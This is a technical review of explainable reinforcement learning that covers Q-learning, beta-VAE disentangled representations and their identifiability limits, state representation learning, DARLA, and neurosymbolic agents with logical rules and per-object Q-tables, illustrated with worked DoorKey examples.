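# Explainable reinforcement-learning agents: disentangled representations, symbolic decision layers, logical rules and self-attention

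## Why learned agents are hard to explain, and the proposed alternatives

Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable. An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a game, a robot simulation or a set of traffic lights, and improves by trial and error. Many of the best-known agents choose their actions using deep neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A person who inspects those numbers learns almost nothing about why the agent acts as it does.

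Researchers have responded to this problem in two ways. Some explain the network after training, without changing it. Others build the agent from parts that a person can read: internal variables that each track one property of the scene, symbols that stand for objects, logical rules, or tables of weights between objects. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that people can inspect a readable agent before deploying it. Such an agent is also easier to debug.

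### How an agent learns

DoorKey is a small grid world, one of two on which Veronese, Farinelli and Meli tested a training method in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door of the same colour and reach a green square. At each step it receives a *state*, a description of the situation. (Strictly, DoorKey supplies only an observation, the 7 × 7 block of tiles in front of the agent.) The agent then takes one of five *actions*: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up or open. The environment returns a *reward*, which is zero until the agent reaches the green square and is then 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). For example, an agent that takes 20 of 100 allowed steps earns 0.82.

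A *policy*, written π, is the function that selects an action in each state. Learning means searching for a policy with a high expected return. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of all rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ below 1. Two *value functions* describe the expected return under a policy. V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows the policy from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

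Q-learning, a classic algorithm, estimates the second function for the best possible policy. After each step from s to a new state s′ it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where α sets the size of the correction and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the current estimate for picking up the blue key is 0.50, the action earns no reward, and the best estimate in the next state is 0.80. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the new estimate is 0.50 + 0.5 × (0.72 − 0.50) = 0.61. Value seeps backwards in this way, from the green square to the door and from the door to the key. Once the estimates have settled, the policy is simply to take the action with the highest one.

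In a tiny world, the program can keep these estimates in a table with one row per state. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives such a table as the simplest example of a readable agent, since a user can look up the row and compare the actions. Even this table explains little, because the row lists 0.61 for "pick up" and, say, 0.40 for "turn left", but not the reason for the difference, which is that the colours match.

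The table can't be used when the states are images, because there are far too many possible images. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces it with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs the Q-values of all actions at once. Proximal policy optimisation, the other widely used method, trains a network to output action probabilities directly. In both methods, the network computes its outputs from the whole input, using weights shared across all situations, so no single row or entry corresponds to "blue key, blue door".

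This matters most when an agent succeeds for the wrong reason. If the matching key were the nearer one in every training grid, a network that steers to the nearest key would earn the same reward as one that matches colours, and we could not tell them apart from their five output numbers. Such shortcuts occur in practice. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, describes an image classifier that could decide a picture's label from a watermark.

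### What an explanation could be about

People who ask for an explanation of an agent may want any of three things, and an explanation that provides one may not provide the others.

They may want to know why the agent took *a particular action*, such as turning towards the blue key rather than the yellow one. This is harder to explain for a reinforcement-learning agent than for an image classifier, whose reasons lie in the picture it is given. The agent earns no reward when it picks up a key, which becomes useful about a dozen steps later, when the door opens. Bekkemoen therefore asks whether an explanation covers an action's short-term and long-term consequences as well as its immediate context. A heat map that highlights the blue key covers only the immediate context.

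They may instead want to know what the agent does in general, including in grids they have never seen it play. *TREX* (2026), which explains agents through their trajectories, follows common usage and calls explanations of single decisions "local" and explanations of the overall pattern "global". The colour-matcher and the nearest-key agent may have identical local explanations in a hundred grids but different global ones.

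The question may also be what the agent represents, such as whether anything inside it stands for the colour of the door. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes an early attempt to answer this, in which Zahavy and colleagues projected the internal activations of a DQN onto a two-dimensional map and found that the network had grouped game states into a hierarchy. Knowing what a network encodes is not enough to establish what it uses, since an agent might encode the door's colour and ignore it when it acts.

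### One scene in five notations

The proposals differ in what they represent explicitly between the agent's visual input and its action. A DoorKey scene with a blue key, a yellow key and a locked blue door can serve as an example.

*Pixels.* If each of the 49 visible tiles is a picture 8 pixels wide and 8 high, the scene is a list of 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 colour intensities. "Key" is not among them. A plain deep network starts here and has to find whatever it needs. (DoorKey itself is kinder: it codes every tile as a triple of object, colour and state, so that much of the work of perception is already done.)

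A disentangled (sometimes called "disaggregated") representation compresses the picture into a few numbers, each of which tracks one property: the agent's column, the agent's row, the blue key's column, the blue key's row, the door's colour, and whether the door is open. A person can read the vector if each slot tracks only one thing. However, the slots are fixed, so the vector has no place for a third key and cannot express "whichever key matches the door".

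*A list of objects.* An object-centric state has one entry per thing, and the list can grow:

- k1: key, blue, column 2, row 3
- k2: key, yellow, column 5, row 1
- d1: door, blue, locked, column 4, row 6

*A table of attention weights.* Self-attention is a network operation that computes a weight for every ordered pair of entities and then updates each entity with a mixture of the others in those proportions. With invented numbers, the result for this scene might be:

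| Entity being updated | from agent | from k1 | from k2 | from d1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| k1 (blue key) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| k2 (yellow key) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| d1 (blue door) | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Each row adds up to 1. The door takes most of its update from the blue key. The network may have linked them by colour, but the table would look the same if it had linked them because they were close together, since it shows only the strength of each link.

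*A rule.* Logic states the relation outright, and the vocabulary it needs is small. A *constant* names one particular thing: k1, k2, d1. A *variable*, written with a capital letter, can stand for anything: X, Y. A *predicate* is a property or relation that is true or false of things, such as key or samecolor. A predicate applied to constants and true in the scene is a *ground fact*, and this scene yields four that matter: key(k1), key(k2), door(d1) and samecolor(k1, d1). A *rule* joins predicates into an if-then statement. Veronese and colleagues give this one for DoorKey:

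`pickup(X) :- key(X), door(Y), samecolor(X,Y).`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and", so the rule is to pick up X if X is a key, Y is a door, and X and Y have the same colour. A program applies the rule by substituting constants for the variables. With X = k2 and Y = d1, the rule does not apply, because samecolor(k2, d1) is not on the list and so counts as false. With X = k1 and Y = d1, every condition holds, and the conclusion is pickup(k1). The main attraction of the notation is that the reason for the choice is written in the rule, so the nearest-key agent would need a visibly different one. The same rule also covers grids with ten keys, or with colours that never appeared in training, provided that some component still correctly detects which objects have the same colour.

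The rule covers only part of a policy. In DoorKey, the pickup action works only when the agent stands directly in front of the key, and the rule doesn't specify how to get there. Veronese and colleagues therefore use such rules as partial advice to a DQN, so the resulting agent is still a neural network. The advice makes the recommended actions more likely while the agent explores and rescales their Q-values while it exploits what it has learned.

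### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

The literature uses "interpretable" and "explainable" loosely, often as synonyms. Glanois and colleagues define interpretability as a passive quality of a model, while explainability is supplied by an external method, usually a post-hoc one, for a model that lacks it. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) reproduces a much-cited definition from Rudin and colleagues, in which an interpretable model obeys domain-specific constraints that keep its reasoning understandable. Rudin and colleagues prefer such models to black boxes with added explanations wherever the stakes are high. They add that a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that they may decide not to.

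"Readable" covers at least two properties. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through its computation by hand, and *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. Glanois and colleagues note that the type of model guarantees neither, since nobody can follow a very deep decision tree, but a person may be able to follow a network with a few hidden units. A model can also be simulatable without being decomposable. If we replace `samecolor` in the rule above with `feature_203`, an output of some trained network, a person can still execute the rule without knowing what it means. Much of the dispute over symbolic agents concerns this case, because a readable decision layer usually takes its inputs from a perception system that nobody can read.

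Many approaches fall between the two camps. Bekkemoen sorted 189 studies into agents simple enough to read directly (18 studies), systems modified before training so that they yield explanations (61), and post-hoc methods (112), with a few studies counted twice. Attention modules belong to the second group. Directly readable agents are the rarest of the three, but the review left out work in which explainability was only a by-product, which excludes much research on objects and relations.

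### How surveys have grouped the proposals

The grouping of disentangled factors, symbolic layers, logic and self-attention into one family comes largely from *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020). They divided the field into transparent algorithms and post-hoc explanation, placing "explanation through representation learning" under the first. They reasoned that a compact, meaningful description of the state offers clues to what the agent treats as relevant. This branch included learned low-dimensional states for robots, disentangled encodings, combinations of symbolic AI with deep learning, and the relational agent of Zambaldi and colleagues, which they imprecisely described as using inductive logic programming and first-order logic.

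Later surveys split this family of methods across different categories. Glanois and colleagues (journal version 2024) sort methods by which component becomes readable: the inputs, the model of the environment, or the decision-making. They place both an early symbolic agent and Zambaldi's attention agent under inputs, but rate the symbolic one as partly decomposable and the attention one as "weak". In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) instead classify explanations by what they point to: features of the input, critical states, training data, or the model itself. Attention falls under features, alongside heat maps, while transparent architectures such as decision trees fall under the model. Newer papers, including *SPOTting the Future* (2026), have adopted this four-level scheme.

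Saulières spreads these proposals across the most categories. He classifies policies made of logical rules as interpretable policies, Zambaldi's agent as relational reinforcement learning, most attention methods as heat maps, and the conversion of raw images into objects or low-dimensional states as "state transformation". The 2020 survey called this last category transparent, but Saulières considers it closer to post-hoc explanation because it replaces an unreadable state with a readable one. Saulières also reports that the field has no agreed taxonomy. The disagreement matters because, although all the proposals are meant to change what the decision is computed from, they make different parts of the agent readable, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

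### Where the positions part

The most basic disagreement is over where the concepts come from. Somebody or something has to supply concepts such as `key` and `samecolor` and connect them to the sensors. Veronese and colleagues assume that a basic set of predicates and a mapping from states to facts are available, and in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) the task designer defines the predicates. Post-hoc methods can have the same problem. *CausalXRL* (2026) fits a causal graph to an agent after training, but it also depends on representations that experts specify.

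Adding structure may also reduce an agent's reward, require more computation or narrow the range of tasks the agent can handle. Heuillet and colleagues found that transparent agents mostly matched the state of the art, but these results were on the specific tasks their designers had built them for.

An explanation may also be untrue or unhelpful. When an agent acts by executing a rule, that rule is by construction the reason for the action, at least down to the predicates. An attention table or heat map needs to be tested, and the usual test, described by Cheng and colleagues, is to remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and see whether performance falls. Researchers have studied usefulness less. Heuillet and colleagues observed that explanations based on learned representations mostly served technical experts, and only 55 of the 238 explainability papers in Saulières's survey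 compared their explanations with those of another method. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) still listed among the field's open questions what advantages interpretable policies have over neural networks and how to measure interpretability without user studies.

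## Disentangled representations that separate the factors of a scene

Each of the six numbers in the DoorKey vector stands for one property, such as the agent's column or the door's colour. A programmer with access to the game's internals could write that vector by hand. Researchers who work on disentangled representations instead train a network, the *encoder*, to produce such a vector from images, and then train the policy on the encoder's output. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) defines a representation as disentangled if each of its units, called *latents*, responds to changes in a single *generative factor* and hardly responds to changes in the others. Generative factors are the properties a graphics program would need to draw the scene, such as an object's position, scale and colour.

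Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) argue for compact state representations in robotics in *State Representation Learning for Control*. A robot's cameras supply many thousands of numbers, but the task may depend only on where one object is in three-dimensional space. If the agent's state contains little more than that position, people can interpret it more easily and the agent can learn its policy from fewer trials, which matters when each trial occupies a real robot.

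People can also experiment on a state of this kind by changing the number for the door's colour, leaving the other five alone, and checking whether the agent still heads for the blue key. If it does, the door's colour did not influence that choice. The same experiment on pixels requires repainting part of the picture, and a network may react to other effects of the repainting as well as to the new colour.

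### Training a β-VAE

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image x into a short vector z, and the decoder redraws the image from z. In a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), the encoder outputs two numbers for each latent, a mean μ and a spread σ. The program then draws the latent's value at random as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The β-VAE adjusts both networks to maximise

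E_q[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over latents for the image x, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the image given z. Under the *prior* p(z), which is fixed in advance, the latents are independent Gaussians, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. It is high when the decoder assigns the original image a high probability given a noisy z.

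The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalizes the encoder for storing information about the image in the latents. For a single latent it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the penalty is zero, but the latent carries no information. If the latent instead encodes the key's column, and a key near the right edge produces μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is ½(4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61) = 3.81 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, therefore treat the term as an upper limit on how much information the latents can carry about each image.

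The factor β sets how heavily the objective penalises encoded information. With β = 1 the method is an ordinary VAE, and encoding the key's column improves the objective if it improves the first term by more than 3.8 nats. With β = 4 the first term has to improve by more than 15.2 nats. A higher β therefore favours a compact code with little duplication. Burgess and colleagues trained a VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150 on images of a single blob on a black background, which vary only in the blob's horizontal and vertical position. The VAE spread the two coordinates over four latents, while the β-VAE used two.

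Higgins and colleagues found that a higher β often blurred the reconstructed images and removed factors that change only a few pixels. This is a problem for an agent, because an object as small as a key may decide the outcome of an episode. Raising β also makes the latents easier to read only up to a point. If they cannot carry all the information the scene's factors require, the encoder has to combine several factors in one latent, which entangles them again.

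Burgess and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why the latents should match the factors people would name, based on the order in which factors become worth encoding. They gave a simplified model the true factors of small white shapes and raised its information limit from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the model used all its capacity for position. It began encoding scale at about 6 nats, followed by shape and rotation. Because the encoder sets a separate spread for each latent, it can encode position precisely and scale less precisely only if the two occupy different latents.

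The argument is weaker for factors of equal importance. In the same experiment, horizontal and vertical position always took equal shares of the capacity, so the hypothesis does not explain why the latents would align with the horizontal and vertical axes rather than the two diagonals. The latents in the original β-VAE experiments did align with the horizontal and vertical axes, and Higgins and colleagues describe such alignment as very common in practice but not guaranteed.

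### Reading and scoring the latents

People use a *latent traversal* to find out what a latent stands for. They encode an image, change one latent in steps from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and decode an image at each step. If a chair turns and nothing else changes, they label the latent "rotation". On photographs of faces, Higgins and colleagues found that one latent of an ordinary VAE changed the direction of the head together with the expression, glasses and apparent gender, while the β-VAE had a latent for direction alone. The label always comes from the person looking at the images. A traversal shows how a latent affects the decoder's output, but not whether a policy uses that latent.

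For a numerical score, Higgins and colleagues devised a test that works as follows:

1. Choose a factor, such as scale.
2. Generate pairs of images that agree on that factor and differ at random on all the others.
3. Encode both images of each pair, and average the absolute differences between their latents over many pairs.
4. Have a simple linear classifier guess from the averaged differences which factor the pairs had in common.

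If one latent tracks only scale, its difference stays near zero and the classifier's task is easy. On 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares, the β-VAE scored 99.23%, principal component analysis (an older linear method) 84.9%, the ordinary VAE 61.58% and raw pixels 45.75%. The β-VAE used two latents for rotation, roughly a sine and a cosine, so its code was not quite one number per property.

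InfoGAN, the main competing method at the time, scored 73.5%. It builds on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator turns random noise into images while a second network is trained to tell them from real ones. InfoGAN divides the noise into an unstructured part and a short code, and trains the generator so that the code has high mutual information with the finished image, meaning that the code can be inferred from the image. Each code variable then tends to control something visible, such as the width of a chair. An agent needs to infer the code from an image, but InfoGAN has only an auxiliary network for this, and Higgins and colleagues also found its training unstable.

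### Learning from actions and rewards as well as images

Both methods learn from a collection of still images. An agent has more to go on, because it knows what it did, what happened next and what it earned. *State representation learning* uses this information to learn a compact state. Lesort and colleagues describe four main training signals, where o is the observation, s the learned state and a the action:

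| Signal | What the network learns | What the state tends to keep | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | redraw oₜ from sₜ | whatever is visually prominent | small objects, however important |
| Forward model | predict sₜ₊₁ from sₜ and aₜ | what changes predictably, above all under the agent's control | a constant state is perfectly predictable |
| Inverse model | infer aₜ from sₜ and sₜ₊₁ | what the agent's actions move | anything the agent cannot move |
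| Priors | satisfy a general assumption about the world | depends on the assumption | one assumption alone can be satisfied trivially |

The priors are penalties on the states themselves. A slowness prior penalises the average of ‖sₜ₊₁ − sₜ‖², on the assumption that important properties seldom change abruptly. A state that never changes would minimise this penalty, so researchers add a variability prior, which penalises states from different moments for being too similar. A causality prior penalises two states for being similar if the same action earned different rewards in them. In DoorKey, this would separate the state where the agent stands in front of the green square from the state where it stands in front of an empty tile, since moving forward earns a reward only in the first.

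The training signals can conflict when they all shape the same numbers, so Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling feature extraction from policy learning*, split a state of 200 numbers into two parts. Reconstruction and reward prediction shaped 198 of them, and an inverse model shaped the other two. In their tasks, a mobile robot or a robotic arm had to reach a randomly placed target, with a reward of +1 for reaching it and −1 for hitting an obstacle. They trained each encoder on 20,000 samples from a robot moving at random, then trained a policy on the encoder's output with proximal policy optimisation. The table gives the average reward per episode and, for the simulated omnidirectional robot, the mean correlation between the learned state and the true positions of the robot and target.

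| Input to the policy | 2D navigation | Robotic arm | Omnidirectional robot | Correlation with true positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 234.4 | 4.2 | 243.7 | 1.00 |
| Raw pixels | 231.5 | 2.6 | 185.2 | – |
| Untrained random encoder | 208.0 | 4.1 | 201.5 | 0.51 |
| Autoencoder | 192.6 | 3.4 | 230.3 | 0.37 |
| All signals on the same numbers | 183.6 | 2.9 | 216.8 | 0.58 |
| Split state | 232.1 | 3.7 | 237.8 | 0.83 |

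The split state performed about as well as raw pixels or better on all of these tasks, and much better on the omnidirectional robot. It was also the most readable of the learned states. Its correlation with the robot's position was 0.98 on both axes, but only 0.61 and 0.73 for the target. Raffin and colleagues inspected the plain autoencoder and found that changing one number in its state moved both the robot and the target in the reconstructed image. They could not have found this defect from the reward alone.

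The table also shows that reward is only loosely related to readability. The autoencoder had the lowest correlation but still earned 230 points on the omnidirectional robot, and an encoder with random weights outperformed every learned state on the arm. An agent can evidently act well on a representation that people can't interpret. Even in the split state, only two of the 200 numbers have a known meaning, and the target's position is encoded somewhere among the other 198.

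### DARLA and transfer to new scenes

*DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017), the best-known use of a β-VAE in reinforcement learning, aimed at robustness more than explanation. Its example is an agent that should pick up oranges and avoid apples, in a world where oranges always lie in blue rooms and apples in red ones. A plain deep network may learn "orange in a blue room" as a single feature. If the rooms are swapped, the feature disappears and the policy fails. An agent with separate latents for fruit and room can learn a policy that ignores the room.

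DARLA has three stages. A β-VAE first learns to encode images without any reward. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a policy on its latents. Finally, they test the policy in changed surroundings without further training. In one task, the agent earned +1 for each can or balloon it collected and −1 for each hat or cake. During policy training, it saw cans and hats only in green rooms, and the test put them in pink ones. In another task, the agent learned to reach for an object with a simulated robotic arm. The researchers then tested it with new object colours and camera angles, or on a real arm.

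Across tasks and learning algorithms, transfer improved by a median factor of 2.7 over the baseline agents. Two control versions with entangled encoders trained on the same images did significantly worse, so the gain cannot be due to the extra images. When Higgins and colleagues varied β, the disentanglement score correlated with transfer at r = 0.6.

Two details limit what this result shows. The researchers trained the encoder on images that together showed every object in every room, to avoid a misleading correlation between the two. This required knowing in advance that object and room were the factors to separate. Also, at the values of β needed for disentangling, the objects vanished from the reconstructed images of the rooms, so the researchers had to replace the pixel comparison in the first term of the objective with a comparison of features from another trained network.

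The correlation with β is also hard to interpret, because raising β discards information as well as separating it. On the robot arm, DARLA stored information in 8 of its 32 latents, while the entangled version used all 32. Some of the improvement may come from the policy having fewer irrelevant details to overfit to.

### Why unlabelled images cannot settle the axes

Higgins and colleagues presented the β-VAE as wholly unsupervised, meaning that it learns without labels for the factors. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no unsupervised method can separate the factors in general.

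Suppose that images differ only in the key's column z₁ and its row z₂, and that these are independent standard Gaussians. (Real columns are whole numbers, but Gaussians make the sums easy.) Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The variables u₁ and u₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Since they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent. The pair (u₁, u₂) therefore has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). A decoder that rotates the axes back before generating an image produces the same images from u as the original decoder produces from z.

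The two codes are very different for a reader. If the key moves by one unit along z₁, z₂ stays the same, but u₁ and u₂ both change by 0.71, so neither u₁ nor u₂ represents the column or the row. The images give no basis for preferring z to u, and collecting more of them doesn't help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) argues that this holds even with infinite data.

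The theorem applies to any two or more independent factors with a probability density, not only Gaussian ones. Such factors can be recoded in infinitely many ways so that every new number depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same. The theorem rules out unsupervised disentanglement without an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that a suitable bias could exploit the structure of real scenes. The separate spread for each latent in a β-VAE is one such bias, and it yields readable axes only where it suits the data.

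Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test how well existing biases work. They combined six VAE variants, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. In many cases, differences in seed let a model with a bad setting score higher than one with a good setting.

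The study found no way to recognise the good runs without labels, and neither the reconstruction error nor the KL term was a reliable guide. Settings that had worked on one set of images beat or equalled a randomly chosen model on another only 59.3% of the time, even under the same measure of disentanglement. As the penalty rose, most of the methods made the noisy samples of the latents less correlated but the means more correlated, and the means are what people normally use as the representation.

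Computing the scores also requires labels. Locatello and colleagues compared six scores, including the one from the β-VAE paper and the mutual information gap, which measures how much more information the best latent carries about a factor than the second-best does. Five of the six broadly agreed, though the degree of agreement varied with the images. All six require either the true values of the factors for many images or the program that generated the images. A team can therefore verify that a representation is readable only if the team already has a list of the concepts it hopes to find.

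The study also casts doubt on the practical benefits of disentanglement. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help classifiers learn from fewer examples, whereas the DARLA paper had reported that agents learned faster with more disentangled latents. Locatello and colleagues say it is unclear whether disentanglement caused earlier successes of this kind. They also concede that their models seldom disentangled reliably and that they did not test interpretability.

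### Labels, time and the agent's own actions

Researchers have responded to the theorem by giving the encoder more than unlabelled still images. One option is weak labels, such as pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. If only the key's column differs between two images, the readable code changes in one number and the rotated code in two, so favouring codes with fewer changes selects the readable axes. But an agent exploring a new environment rarely has such pairs, and nobody can label the images before the agent has seen them.

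Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, use the order of an agent's observations to disentangle its representation. They add a classifier to an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. The classifier receives the latents of two observations and has to decide whether one directly followed the other. Some false pairs come from different episodes, and the classifier can recognise these by properties that stay fixed throughout an episode, such as colours. Other false pairs come from separate moments of the same episode, and it can recognise these only by properties that change, such as positions.

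The form of the classifier encourages the separation. Its score is a sum with one term per latent, and each term compares that latent only with its own value in the other observation. Suppose the door's colour is fixed within an episode while the agent's column changes at every step. A latent that holds only the colour will match from one step to the next. A latent that mixes the two keeps changing, so it cannot be used alone to determine whether the colour matched. But comparisons over time cannot separate two Gaussian factors that drift in the same way, because rotating the pair gives two mixtures that also drift in that way.

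The method learns the representation and the policy together. Dunion and colleagues report that it achieved higher disentanglement scores than the agents they compared it with. When the colours changed to ones not seen in training, their agents recovered faster than the same algorithms without the classifier. On one task, balancing a pole on a cart, their agents also outperformed an agent whose training included the test colours.

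Factors can also be separated by how actions affect them. Lesort and colleagues describe a *selectivity* objective that trains one small policy for each latent and rewards it for changing only that latent. Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, aim only to separate what the agent controls from what it does not. One predictor forecasts the controllable part of the state from the whole current state and the action. A second forecasts the uncontrollable part without seeing the action, so anything that depends on the action makes its forecasts worse. A third network tries to infer the uncontrollable part from the controllable one, and the encoder is trained to make that impossible. A further penalty pushes the codes of different images apart so that the encoder does not give every image the same code.

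In a set of four small mazes, two latents encoded the agent's position and a third identified the maze. The separation also appeared in a family of more than 25 million random mazes, where the agent had to find a key. A policy trained on the frozen latents performed about as well as a DQN variant trained end to end, whose encoding showed very little structure. When Kooi and colleagues let the agent plan three moves ahead within the two position latents, it outperformed both.

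Kooi and colleagues also tried the inverse model that had worked well for Raffin and colleagues, but it failed. In a dead end, most moves leave the agent where it is, so comparing the states before and after does not show which move it attempted. The right training signal evidently depends on the environment, and someone has to judge the result, as Kooi and colleagues did when they chose their settings by looking at plots of the latents.

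Kooi and colleagues' method leaves some of the original ambiguity. They cite a theoretical result that contrastive losses, which push different images apart, can recover the true factors up to an orthogonal linear transformation, meaning a rotation or reflection. This is the same ambiguity that made u and z indistinguishable. In practice, a latent that tracks the agent's horizontal position after one training run may track its vertical position, with the sign reversed, after the next. A person has to label the latents again after each run, and they expect this to become much harder as the number of factors grows.

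Most of these methods also assume that the factors vary independently, which fails in the situations where people most want an explanation. If the matching key is nearly always the nearer one, an encoder trained to make its latents independent cannot give "nearer" and "matching" a latent each. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relaxes the assumption with a method called CMID, which requires only that the latents be independent given the history of latents and actions. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, an overview by the same group of their work, describes the tests. The agent had to control one of two objects that needed different policies, and during training the object's colour was strongly correlated with which one it was. When the researchers reversed the correlation, the agent with CMID lost little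 or no performance. The overview adds that the field has no agreed definition of disentanglement for correlated factors and no way to measure it.

### A readable input to an unreadable policy

Nearly all of these agents still use a deep network to turn latents into actions. One version of DARLA is an exception, since it looks up remembered situations in a table. Disentangling makes the network's input readable, but it doesn't make it any clearer how the network chooses an action from that input.

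In DoorKey, even a perfect disentangled representation would not show how an agent chooses a key. Suppose an encoder outputs a vector with the position and colour of each key and of the door, and the position of the agent. The colour-matching agent and the nearest-key agent could both run on that same vector. To tell them apart, a person would have to edit the vector so that the yellow key is closer to the agent, and watch what the agent does. Such tests are precise and easy to run when the vector has only a few numbers with clear meanings. But each test covers one situation, and 200 numbers of mostly unknown meaning allow far more combinations than anyone could try.

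Models with a separate slot for each object try to remove the limit imposed by the vector's fixed length, but a longer list of properties still doesn't include a rule for choosing between keys. For people to be able to read such a rule, the part of the agent that makes the decision must also use symbols.

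## Symbolic decision layers on top of neural perception

A neural network turns pixels into a description of the scene as objects and relations, and a symbolic decision layer chooses actions from that description. Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) argued for this design in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, starting from four weaknesses of deep reinforcement-learning agents: they need very large amounts of training data, often fail on a new task that closely resembles the old one, do not plan, and offer no chain of reasons that a person could follow.

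Classical symbolic AI had nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its programs stored knowledge in sentences made of predicates and constants, which can be recombined without limit, so a fact about keys in general also applies to a new key. But programmers wrote the symbols by hand, and only they knew what the symbols meant. Nothing in the program connected `key` to what a camera receives, which is known as the symbol grounding problem.

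Garnelo and colleagues proposed a neural "back end" that learns to turn images into symbols and a symbolic "front end" that learns which action to take given those symbols. In their survey *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Acharya, Raza and colleagues (2023) call systems "learning for reasoning" when a network extracts symbols and a symbolic component decides. They call the reverse "reasoning for learning", which fits the DoorKey agent of Veronese and colleagues, whose rules only advise a DQN.

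The attraction for explanation is that the front end works on symbols throughout, so its computation is already a chain of reasons.

### The 2016 prototype

Garnelo and colleagues tested the idea on a simple game. The agent is a plus sign that moves up, down, left or right on a board of crosses and circles. It earns +1 for touching a cross and −1 for touching a circle, and the touched object disappears. The prototype turns pixels into an action in five steps.

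1. *Find the objects.* A small convolutional autoencoder, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, learns from 5,000 randomly generated pictures of the board. The program takes the strongest filter response at each pixel and treats the pixels above a threshold as objects.
2. *Assign types.* The program compares the object's responses across all filters with those of the types it already knows. If the sum of squared differences is small enough, the object gets that type. Otherwise the program creates a new one.
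3. *Track the objects.* To decide whether an object in one frame is the same as an object in the next, the program computes L = w₁/(1 + d) + w₂T + w₃/(1 + ΔN). Here d is the distance between the two, T is the learned probability that an object of the first type turns into the second, and ΔN is the difference in their numbers of neighbours.
4. *Record relations.* The program replaces absolute positions with positions relative to other objects, and notes how these change between frames. It ignores pairs that are further apart than a fixed radius.
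5. *Choose an action.* The agent keeps a separate Q-table for each pair of object types, such as agent and cross. It looks up every pair currently in range, adds the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

The separate tables make learning fast. A single table for the whole board would need a row for every arrangement of objects, and the agent would visit most rows rarely or never. The agent–cross table needs only one row for each relation between the agent and a cross, and experience with any cross on the board updates it.

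Garnelo and colleagues manually set the threshold for treating two objects as the same type, the weights w₁ to w₃ and the radius. They also chose relative position as the relation to record. They describe the architecture as learning end to end, but in the prototype the autoencoder learns first and separately, so the reward doesn't influence which symbols it produces.

### One decision worked by hand

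Suppose a cross lies two tiles above the agent and a circle lies immediately to its right. For simplicity, assume each table depends only on the current relative position and contains the values the agent would learn if its object were alone on the board. With γ = 0.9, a cross is worth 0.9 if the agent reaches it on its second move and 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 if the agent reaches it on its fourth. A circle is worth −1 if the agent steps on it and 0 if the agent can avoid it.

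| Action | Agent–cross table | Agent–circle table | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| down | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| left | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| right | 0.73 | −1 | −0.27 |

The agent moves up, and a person can trace why. The cross makes "up" the best action, and the circle rules out "right". Garnelo and colleagues give a similar example when they write that each decision has "a humanly-comprehensible chain of justifications". But the chain is short and ends at the number 0.90. The table doesn't record that this number stands for a cross two moves away, so we had to work that out ourselves.

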